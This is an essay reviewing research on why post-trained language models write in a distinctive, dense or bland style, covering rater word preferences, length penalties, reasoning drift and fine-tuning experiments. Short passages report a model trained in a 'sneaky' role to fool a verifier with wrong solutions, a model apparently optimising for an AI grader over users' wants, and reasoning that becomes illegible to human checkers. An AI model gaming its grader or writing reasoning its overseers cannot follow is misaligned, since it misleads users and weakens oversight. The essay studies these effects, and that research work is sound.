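Typicality bias explains sameness better than it explains stock phrases. Under this account, post-training should make a word rarer if the starting model gives it a lower probability than its alternatives, yet post-trained models use "delve" far more than people do. The theory could still explain why a model names so many heroines Elara, if that was already its most likely name for a fantasy heroine. But it doesn't fit the rare word pairs that Clark and colleagues found in 2026 models, which suggests that some other pressure produces them.

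To recover variety without retraining, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, and sometimes worse. Asking for many answers may therefore matter more than asking for their probabilities. Either way, some of the lost variety was evidently still in the models.

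### Small preferences and common words

Raters may also favour particular words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. The instruct version used "underscore" as a verb about 125 times per million words, and the base version four times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million.

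They then tested whether people like such words. Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers selected 30 pairs. In each pair, one version had many of the words the instruct model favoured and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% were for the version with more of the words.

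Even a preference this slight could change a model a great deal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. If a model wrote both versions equally often before training, it would write the preferred version 72% of the time afterwards with β at 0.1, and 87% of the time with β at 0.05.

But the preference may not be real. The main statistical test treated every choice as independent, although each person made as many as 20. A second analysis that allowed for differences between people and between abstracts also gave 52.4%, but with a margin of about three points either way, which includes an even split. Participants also tended to reject versions containing "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does now.

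### Length and formatting

The idea that raters reward long, heavily formatted answers rests mainly on work from before 2025, so it describes the raters and models of that time. LMSYS, for instance, corrected its ranking for length and formatting in 2024. Longer stories also tended to win in the Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues collected. Juzek and Ward cite a 2024 study in which slight differences in raters' preferences for features such as bold type and emoji led to large differences in a model's behaviour.

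A reward model can easily learn to reward the wrong features from such choices. Suppose people choose the better of two reports on a boiler, and it has headings because its writer took more care. After thousands of similar pairs, the reward model may give higher scores to headings in general. The language model can then raise its score by adding headings to a three-line message that doesn't need them. The reward model may also favor length, even in answers that aren't thorough, because thorough answers tend to be long.

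This would explain why earlier chat assistants gave long, bulleted answers, but not why readers in 2026 complain of clipped and overpacked prose. Training on checkable answers is a more likely cause of those complaints.

### Where in training the style changes

If a base model and its post-trained version write differently, human ratings aren't necessarily the cause. The two often work from different prompts, because a base model can only continue a text, and the post-trained version has also been through several kinds of post-training.

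Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared older base models with newer instruction-trained ones. The older group included early Llama models, Falcon and Mistral, and the newer group included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. All of them wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words. The researchers then analysed the text with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured variety with the Shannon index:

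H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here *p* is each grammatical construction's share of the total. If a writer uses four constructions equally often, H is 1.39. If one makes up 70% and the others 10% each, H falls to 0.94.

The newspaper's prose hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and its grammar was more varied than any model's. The newer models had less varied grammar than the older ones and used a narrower range of word types, such as verbs that take an object. The older models, though, had used a wider range of word types than the journalists.

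| Writer | Average sentence length in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22 | 32% |
| Older base models | 18–19 | 35–39% |
| Newer instruction-trained models | 26–30 | 1–4% |

The newer models' sentences were long but easier for the grammar software to analyse. They had fewer names, dates and measurements, and more often ended with phrases like "killing all on board". GPT-4o also very rarely quoted people.

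Instruction training may have caused much of this, but the experiment can't prove it. The groups differed in age, size and model family as well as in training. Only the newer models were told to write as professional journalists, with a suggested length of two or three sentences. These instructions could encourage long sentences and discourage fragments. A model given only a headline would also have to invent names and dates, which could explain why it leaves them out. The study covers only news writing, and its "newer" models date from 2024 or earlier.

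In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared each base model with its own post-trained version. They gave both the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. In all five kinds of text they used, including news, fiction and college essays, the post-trained versions shared fewer and shorter runs of words with a large collection of text from before 2023 than the base models did. The detector Pangram labelled 98.5% of the post-trained versions' continuations as machine-written, compared with 9.2% of the base models'.

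The researchers then looked for this style inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity as it wrote, subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's, and removed that difference while the post-trained model was writing. In eight of 11 models, the share of text that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Removing random patterns of activity had no such effect. Much of what the detector recognises can therefore come from a single internal pattern that post-training adds.

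The method barely worked on two models, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and a Tulu 3 model, so the pattern is not equally simple in every model. Detection rates also don't measure quality. A detector trained mostly on chatbot text would miss text from base models, however badly written.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the earlier work on word overuse to six model families. They gave base and instruct models the first halves of 42,000 medical abstracts, then checked which words appeared in a 50-word stretch of each continuation. Their measure subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. For example, if a word appears in 10% of the human stretches, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's, the instruct model's rate is 10 points above the human rate and 8 points above the base model's.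 The score is the smaller gap, 8, minus the 2 points by which the base model already exceeded the human rate, which leaves 6.

The overuse of words such as "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" appeared mostly after the base stage, but the base models already overused "suggest" about as much as the instruct models did. In five of the six families, the instruct model's overall choice of words was closer to people's than the base model's was. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, however, four of the six instruct models were further from people than their base models were. Many of the overused words were already common in scientific writing, which fits the idea that training exaggerates what is typical.

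Juzek and colleagues attribute the change to preference learning, but they compared only the first and last stages of training. The instruct models had also learned from sample answers, so the measure can't separate the two effects. The models always produced the most likely next word, which may have exaggerated how often they used certain words.

To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers need a copy of the model saved after each one. The Allen Institute publishes these copies for Olmo 3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

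| Line of models | After learning from sample answers | Change from preference training | Change from later reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Stage skipped | Stage skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both the Think and Instruct lines, the largest loss came when the models learned to imitate sample answers, before preference training. The Think model imitated answers from two other models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters as well as the method. The Instruct line started from the Think model's first stage, so its smaller loss partly reflects a recovery.

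In the Instruct line, preference training still removed almost a quarter of the base model's diversity. But some of the preferences in the training data came from a GPT model acting as judge, so even this loss can't be attributed entirely to human taste.

The models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. When the Think model wrote stories, its 16 answers to a prompt used more varied words than the base model's, but their meanings were much more alike. A model judge still preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The post-trained model is probably better for someone who wants one story, but an editor choosing among 16 may find them all much the same.

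## What training on checkable answers does to prose

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on checkable answers produced the clipped, unusual phrasing that users complained about in 2026. When a model fixes a bug or solves an equation, a program checks only the result, so a clear explanation and a baffling one earn the same reward. If training also penalizes length, because long outputs are expensive and a model can take in only so much text at once, the baffling explanation may earn more because it is shorter.

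Under this hypothesis, rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep text readable, and penalizing length tends to make it denser.

### A length penalty in miniature

Clark and colleagues could not retrain a frontier model, so they tested the effect of a length penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. For example, if the event was "mail", the agent "he", the theme "a book" and the recipient "the kids", then "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" would both be correct, but the first is one token shorter.

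The model wrote 16 sentences for each description. A program gave each sentence 1 point if it used every phrase in the right grammatical role and 0 if it didn't, then subtracted a small amount, λ, for every token. Training made sentences more likely if they scored above the average of their group of 16, and less likely if they didn't.

The researchers tried four values of λ: 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Half of the runs also had a penalty (β = 0.04) for drifting from the original model, the same kind that developers use in preference training. They ran each of the eight combinations three times.

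Suppose the model writes these two sentences:

> The clerk knew the answer was wrong.

> The clerk knew that the answer was wrong.

If each word and full stop counts as one token, the sentences have eight and nine tokens. With λ at 0.03, their rewards are:

without "that": 1 − (0.03 × 8) = 0.76

with "that": 1 − (0.03 × 9) = 0.73

If the model wrote eight copies of each, the average would be 0.745, so the short form would be 0.015 above it and the long form 0.015 below. The difference is tiny, but it always favors the short form. "The clerk knew was wrong" is shorter still, but it leaves out a required phrase and scores −0.18. The penalty for dropping a necessary word is therefore much larger than the gain from dropping an optional one.

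The drift penalty limits how far this can go. The odds of the short form rise by a factor of exp(λ × tokens saved ÷ β), according to the formula for preference training. Here that factor is exp(0.75), or about 2.1, so a model that first used each form half the time would end up using the short one about 68% of the time. The figure would be 56% with λ at 0.01 and 92% with λ at 0.1. Without a drift penalty, the preference can keep growing until training stops.

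The results fit this arithmetic. Without the drift penalty, every length penalty, however small, led the model to use the short form more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions with an optional "that". With the drift penalty, the preference grew more gradually as λ rose. With neither penalty, the final share of short forms was anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the run, so the reward for correctness alone evidently didn't favour short sentences.

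People are more likely to include the word "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, whereas the model trained without a drift penalty dropped it almost regardless of context.

### How far the habit spread

Clark and colleagues then checked whether the model also preferred short forms in constructions it had not practised.

| Construction | Short form | Long form | Tokens saved | Did the length penalty favour the short form? |
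|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative (trained) | the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | 1 | Yes |
| Clause after a verb (trained) | knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | 1 | Yes |
| Clause after an adjective | was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | 1 | Yes |
| "So that" | so we could follow | so that we could follow | 1 | Yes |
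| Possessive | the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | 1 | Only without the drift penalty |
| "All of" | all the cookies | all of the cookies | 1 | No, the original model already preferred it |
| Purpose | to catch the train | in order to catch the train | 2 | No |
| Active or passive | a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | usually 2 | No |

The model's habit of dropping "that" spread easily to new uses of the word but hardly to anything else. If the model had learned a general rule to save tokens, it should have changed most in constructions where it could save two, but those didn't change. It may have learned little more than to drop "that". The possessive may be an exception because it resembles another trained pair, "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife". The short form in that pair also drops a preposition and reverses two nouns.

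The short sentences are also easy to read. Only one construction in the table, the object relative without "that", is among the features the researchers had counted in frontier models, and "the book the professor wrote" is a mild case of it. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to be terse, but not that the same penalty would produce phrases like "the Sunday opening cost estimate the council footnoted".

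### From the toy task to frontier models

The best evidence that something similar happens in larger models comes from the Olmo family. The difficult features were more common in the instruct model than in the base model, and more common still in the reasoning model, Olmo Think. Training on checkable answers was a large part of what made Olmo Think a reasoning model.

However, Olmo Think could have picked up the style earlier, from the QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 answers it had learned to imitate. The rewards in its later reinforcement learning also included two measures of general quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the family, shows the 7-billion-parameter reasoner's responses growing longer during this training before they levelled off, so a penalty on total length can't easily explain the style. Its final answers might still have become terser, because reasoning usually makes up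 most of such a model's output.

Some researchers reward density on purpose. *InfoDensity* (2026) describes a training method for reasoning models that rewards reasoning in which uncertainty falls quickly and stays low, and gives more credit when the reasoning is short. So the pressure towards density exists outside the toy task, though this method applies it to the reasoning rather than to the answer a user reads.

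Commercial developers don't publish their rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude or GPT models were trained with a length penalty, or how strong it was. Clark and colleagues accept that finding the cause would require studying frontier models as they are trained. At about the same time, models also began to reason before answering, to work through long sessions as agents, and to write much of their text for programmers.

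Programmers' language may account for some of the density. Deng told the University of Waterloo that expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" already existed in technical fields, and that the models combine terms from many fields. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes an example from Deng's translator, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. An engineer in a hurry might write the same sentence with no reward involved. Deng adds that people who know the style can understand an agent's output immediately, so part of the problem is using it with readers who don't.

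Requests for short answers might have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, recommends telling the model to shorten its output by leaving out details, not by compressing the text into fragments, abbreviations and arrows. Anthropic probably added this advice because the model sometimes compresses its text this way when asked to be brief.

### When only the answer counts

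Text can become hard to follow even when a model isn't penalized for length. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, two years before the complaints about "Claudish". The model wrote out its solutions, and a program rewarded it only for correct final answers.

The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave solutions from different points in training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where catching mistakes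 mattered most.

This is good evidence that a reward for correctness doesn't keep writing readable. It doesn't support the claim about density, because these solutions became unreadable by getting longer. The contractors also had very little time, and someone with ten minutes might have done better.

Later models showed similar problems in their reasoning, the text they write before an answer. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from early 2025, mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. A penalty for mixing languages made it more readable but less accurate. They also cite Jose (2025), who found illegible passages in the reasoning of frontier models. Removing those passages made the models perform considerably worse.

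Sullivan and Koller have since given a mathematical account of why this can happen. In their setting, a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected reward depends only on this probability:

P(correct answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(correct answer, given that reasoning)

The model's expected reward is a sum over every reasoning text it might write. If a plain text and a garbled one lead to the correct answer equally often, the model can shift probability from one to the other without losing reward. Sullivan and Koller prove that nothing in this kind of training limits how far a model's language can drift from human language. Training on sample answers does limit this drift, because the samples stay the same.

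The proof shows only that drift is possible. To see when it occurs, the researchers trained three small base models on school mathematics, once by imitating written solutions and once with rewards for correct answers. They then cut off each model's reasoning at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer from the remaining text, without the question.

| Base model | Problems solved before training | Solved after training on checkable answers | Reasoning compared with the imitation-trained version |
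|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | Harder to follow |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | Harder to follow |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | About the same |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways to solve problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning new tasks. If so, frontier models would be especially prone to it, because developers train them on the hardest tasks available. Three models are too few to establish this, since Qwen may differ from the other two in many ways. Another limitation is that the readers were models rather than people.

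Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a similar test on a larger scale. They collected 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and gave weaker models incomplete versions to finish. Reasoning from the highest-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped the weaker models least. Strong models may leave out steps that only weaker models need.

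### Whether private reasoning leaks into answers

Most users never see this reasoning, but Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has suggested that its style carries over into the answers they read.

The idea is plausible because a model writes its reasoning and its answer in the same way. The software developer Ronacher points out that reasoning is just text that the model produces before its final answer, with special markers to separate the two. Training that changes how a model writes one could easily change how it writes the other. The reasoning also stays in the model's context as it writes the answer, so the model could copy a label from it that the reader has never seen.

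The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's guide, which warns that after long conversations or many steps of agent work, Claude Fable 5 can produce text with chains of arrows, overly technical phrasing and "references to thinking the user never saw". Such references can appear only if some of the model's hidden thinking has carried over into the answer. The guide doesn't say how often this happens, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the same process explains the model's style in a short chat.

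In one of Clark and colleagues' coding sessions, Claude Opus 5 wrote that every behavioural test "was verified red against the original", and used this odd wording four times. Programmers call a failing test red, so the phrase presumably means that the tests failed on the old code, as they should. It looks like a label from the model's working notes, though it could also be ordinary programmers' slang in an unusual combination.

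The results for Olmo Think fit the conjecture without proving it. It was the only small model that wrote as densely as the frontier models and the only one that writes out its reasoning, but its training also differed in other ways. Clark and colleagues did not analyse any model's reasoning, so their figures can't show whether an odd phrase appeared there first. Researchers could test this with open models by looking for the phrase in the reasoning, then deleting it and having the model write the answer again.

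For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends instructing the model to write its final summary in complete sentences, explain each item as if it were new, and drop any labels it made up along the way, because "the vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs." Anthropic says this helps but gives no figures. If a sentence or two of instruction is enough, the model can already write plainly but is writing for the wrong reader.

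### Rewarding ease of reading

Developers could also make the reward depend on a reader again. Kirchner and colleagues used a much smaller model, the verifier, as that reader and trained it to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained the main model in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so wrong solutions had to be subtler to convince it.

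By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the model solved far more problems than before. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the main model. A verifier as large as the main model led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check.

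Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the highest reward it can reach, and they argue that some loss of this kind is therefore unavoidable. But their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and people sometimes give wrong answers. A model that was always right, in clear English, would therefore count as infinitely far from human language. They reply that if a model gives a correct answer after human-like but mistaken reasoning, it has changed what the words mean. This is a fair point about such a case, but it doesn't prove that a model has to write badly to give correct answers.

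A different remedy uses the theory that people prefer to spread information evenly. An optional "that" helps when the next words are surprising, because it warns the reader that a clause is coming. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this idea. They measured how surprising a model finds each token, then scored every run of three tokens:

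unevenness = |first + third − 2 × middle|

If the surprise rises steadily from 2 to 3 to 4, the unevenness is 0. If it jumps from 2 to 6 and back to 2, as when an unfamiliar term interrupts a familiar phrase, the unevenness is 8. Li and Xu used pairs of answers ranked by a reward model to train two older models, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, to make the better answer in each pair score as smoother. Their score also favours some variation across the whole text, since a speech may begin with light greetings and become dense later.

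That second part helped only slightly. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 46% to 60% without it and to 63% with it. But when Li and Xu reversed it, rewarding evenness across the whole text as well, the win rate fell to 21%. When they rewarded only overall evenness, Mistral's average answer grew from 1,500 tokens to more than 7,000. They suspect the model had learned to write long nonsense as an easy way to score well.

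The final version did about as well as SimPO, an existing form of preference training, in tests judged by language models, not people. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama won 49% of comparisons using the new method and 52% using SimPO. With another model as the judge, it won 63% and 61%, respectively.

The new method did change how Llama used "that". After "My boss confirmed", where a clause is unexpected, the model gave "that" a probability of 50%, compared with 43% after SimPO. The length penalty had the opposite effect on Clark and colleagues' model. But the probability also rose slightly after "My boss thinks", where the word is less useful. Across 4,748 cases from recorded telephone conversations, Llama made the right choice according to the theory 1,021 times, compared with 960 after SimPO and 843 before either method was used, so it was still wrong in nearly four cases out of five. The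 test is also partly circular, because the model's own probabilities determine which choice counts as right.

A reward for even density might leave an overpacked report untouched, because a sentence in which every word is equally surprising is perfectly even, however tiring it is to read. A reward based on understanding would be more direct. For example, a small model that had not seen a coding session could read the agent's summary and answer questions about it, and the agent would get a higher reward when the answers were right. Developers would still have to check that summaries a small model can follow are also easy for people, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their contractors.

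## Whether the weaknesses are lasting limits

Rewarding an agent for summaries that readers understand would help only if models can learn to write them. People doubt that models can learn this for different reasons, and evidence against one reason may not weaken the others.

| Claim | What it assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't write well in principle | Good writing needs something that no training on text can supply, such as experience of the world | A model whose work good readers, in a blind test, rate as highly as that of skilled human writers |
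| Present training and markets prevent it | Models could learn to write well, but developers reward other things and earn more from them | A serious attempt to train a good writer that fails, or models that come to write well without one |
| The fault is mostly in default settings and prompts | Today's models already write well when users ask properly | Prose that stays poor despite detailed instructions and good examples |

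A single model that wrote well would disprove the claim that language models are in principle unable to, but no number of models that write badly would prove it. Any such claim about models' limits may also be true of some kinds of writing and false of others. For example, a model might need only a better prompt to write a clear report on a boiler, but new training to write a good novel.

### Lambert's case against present training

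Nathan Lambert, who helps train the Olmo models, blames training and markets for models' weak prose. His essay *Why AI writing is mid*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, uses examples that include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. He argues that preference training has to balance many aims, such as helpfulness and honesty, and that developers do less to improve style because it is harder to measure than most other aims. Good prose often takes longer to read, but most ChatGPT users want information quickly. People paid a fixed fee per item of training data have a reason to spend little time on anything complex. Developers also train models to avoid strong opinions on sensitive subjects, while Lambert thinks the best writers state their opinions openly.

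He also blames averaging. Developers tune a model for "the average user", although users disagree about what good writing is. Suppose a third of readers like dry humour best, a third warmth and a third formality, and all of them rank neutral prose second. Neutral prose then beats each of the three styles in two-thirds of comparisons, though it is nobody's favourite. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its reward is about 0.69 higher than theirs. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the model writing neutral prose rather than any one of those styles by about a thousand.

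Researchers could test whether averaging is the problem by comparing a model trained on one reader's choices with a model trained on the choices of a thousand readers. If it is, the first model should have a more distinct voice.

Lambert's other argument is about money. He says no developer is willing to give up skill at mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. By his account, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote a little better than other models, but the company soon withdrew it because it was slow and unprofitable. He also expects most of the text that agents write to go unread, and says literary prose would be worse for most of his own uses of AI. The journalist Max Read agrees in Read Max's *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, and adds that most professional writing is also mediocre because too few people will pay for anything better.

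This argument applies better to novels than to reports. Many companies will pay for documents their staff can follow, but few for a distinctive voice. If staff have to read an agent's summary three times, they lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save them.

Lambert does not think the problem is permanent. Base models can write well, though unreliably, and he expects someone to rebuild post-training from start to finish for a model that only writes. He doubts that such a model would come close to the best human writers within a few years, but he sees no fundamental obstacle in the longer term. His job gives him a good view of what developers reward, but his essay contains no measurements, so it can't show how much each cause contributes.

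### Whether models have got worse

In late 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator invited founders to build language models that write better (quoted in full in Fogarty, 2026, *Is AI getting worse at writing?*). Jared Friedman, who wrote the invitation, says that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at coding and mathematics, and that they sound more robotic than the models of 2024 and 2025. He calls this "a structural issue" because, in his view, the rewards that make models good at code also flatten their style. He gives no measurements, and an investor looking for founders has a reason to describe a large gap in the market.

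OpenAI has admitted that its models' writing got worse in one release. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that when someone at a developer town hall in January 2026 asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy", he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. According to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026), users had complained for weeks that the new model's prose was harder to read.

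Altman's admission is stronger evidence than Friedman's claim because Altman had good reason to defend his product. But it is about only one model, and GPT-4.5 was unusually large, so its better prose may have come from its size as well as its training.

The two men also disagree about the cause. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* describes Altman's explanation as a trade-off of resources. If OpenAI simply neglected writing, more effort should improve it without making the model worse at code. If the rewards for correct code damage prose, as Friedman says, a developer has to find a way to reward correct code without that damage, or accept worse code or worse prose. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the features that slow readers down than Opus 5 did, so the damage is not inevitable.

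OpenAI has said little about prose in its more recent statements. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its November 2026 announcement of two models, promotes them for professional work, coding and computer use, and for needing fewer output tokens. Rakt (2026), in *Le nouveau ChatGPT vient de sortir, il promet des textes plus humains*, reports that one of the two writes more natural text. But according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, early testers complained of confusing responses, and OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Both reports could be right, because an answer made of natural sentences can still be confusing.

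Altman said at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in future releases. The remark, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doesn't mention writing. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, and that this may differ from what the user wanted.

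To find out whether models have got worse, researchers would need the same readers to judge successive models' responses to the same requests together, without knowing which were older. They couldn't reuse old ratings, because a phrase that seemed fresh in 2024 may be a cliché by 2026. They would also need saved texts from models that developers have withdrawn, such as GPT-4.5.

Fogarty describes a narrower comparison by Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models. The share of answers containing "I'd" rose sharply from older models to newer ones. This shows a change in style, but an answer can contain "I'd" and be well written. Epoch AI tested successive models on its own staff's work in October and November 2026, but its rubrics covered much more than prose.

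### Training on one author's books

An experiment with novelists' books gives better evidence about what training can do. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

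The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, divided them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. They excluded the passages on which the test was based from the training.

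The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers. In each comparison, they saw one human and one machine excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The table shows how often they chose the machine's excerpt, with the paper's odds ratios in brackets.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
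| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Other readers | Which is better written? | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| Other readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages because each one divides the odds of choosing the machine's text by the odds of choosing the human's. When readers choose the machine's text 58% of the time, the odds are 58 ÷ 42 (1.38) for the machine and 42 ÷ 58 (0.72) for the human, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. The percentages for the prompted models come from reversing this calculation.

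Before fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the human excerpt almost three times in four. Afterwards they tended to prefer the machine's, though only narrowly on quality (95% interval about 52% to 63%). They also agreed with one another more about quality after fine-tuning (0.67, corrected for chance) than before (0.41). Agreement among the other readers was close to chance both before and after.

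These results count against the claim that prompts are the main problem, at least for literary prose by 2024 models. The prompted models had 20 examples and a description of the style, far more than most users provide, and still lost heavily among expert readers. The results also count against the claim that models can't write well in principle. The fine-tuned GPT-4o still generated one word at a time and had already been through the post-training that Lambert blames for destroying voice.

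However, the experiment hardly tested structure. Everyone received a detailed account of the passage, so the original author had already decided what should happen in it. A 450-word excerpt is also too short to show whether a second chapter builds on the first. The researchers predict that it is only a matter of time before models can write long narratives.

The comparison was also slightly uneven, because each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts. Each model wrote only one excerpt for the test, so the results depend on 30 machine texts. Fine-tuning raised the machine's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30 authors, but lowered it by 14 points for one. Writers also may not do their best work when imitating others. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, note that writers find imitating a style contrived because they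 mainly want to develop their own voice.

Fine-tuning a model and producing 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, so expense alone can't explain why chat assistants write blandly. A model that always sounded like one novelist would make a poor assistant, which supports Lambert's point about serving an average user.

### From a prompt to a whole book

The company Pageshift Entertainment has tried to teach a model to organise a whole book. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) started with about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. Language models divided each chapter into scenes and summarised them, then combined the summaries into chapter plans and a plan for the whole book, with its story arcs and main characters. A model also invented a request that might have led to each book.

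In training, a model with 14 billion parameters learned to reverse the process, starting from the request, writing the plans and then writing the book, with the human author's text as its target. Zierstek and colleagues chose a base model over an assistant because assistants learn to be honest and to clear up confusion, while novels need liars, secrets and narrators who are wrong.

They tested the model on 360 new requests, mostly for modern stories, and scored the first chapters on seven criteria. Language models extracted the relevant facts from each chapter, and fixed rules decided whether it passed. The new model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 beat it on three: making a character's early goal continue to shape the story, making the opening situation clear and controlling the point of view. The new model left an important mystery open in 32% of its first chapters,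 while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each did so in fewer than 8%.

No human readers took part. The company also chose the tests, and some of them reward the delayed answers that novels have and assistants avoid. But the scores do show that training can change a structural habit. Two leading assistants settled almost every question in the first chapter, and a much smaller model learned to do so less often.

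The results for later chapters are weaker. Chapter 1 scored 73% on average for following its plan, chapter 2 scored 65%, and the last chapter scored 51%, with at least one chapter in between as low as 37%. Information also went missing between the levels of the plan. For original fiction, a short preview of the book scored 94% for matching the request, but the book plan scored only 54% for matching the preview, and the first chapter scored 39% for matching the book plan.

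Zierstek and colleagues consider this too unreliable for whole books. Human novelists also depart from their plans, often for the better, so a low score doesn't always indicate a fault. But if a character dies in chapter 9 instead of chapter 20, the chapters in between have to change too, and the scores don't show whether they did.

### Removing the habits

*Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes a much smaller project that used training to remove only the visible faults. Kannike worked with a four-billion-parameter model on a laptop. He wrote a program that gives a text points for habits such as em dashes, "not X, but Y" and lists of three. Human writing usually scores under 15 points per 1,000 words, and the original model scored 121 on 40 new prompts. Kannike had a modified copy of the model answer practice prompts under instructions to write plainly,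 then trained the model to give the best of those answers without the instructions. The version he released in October 2026 scored 12.5 and used no em dashes.

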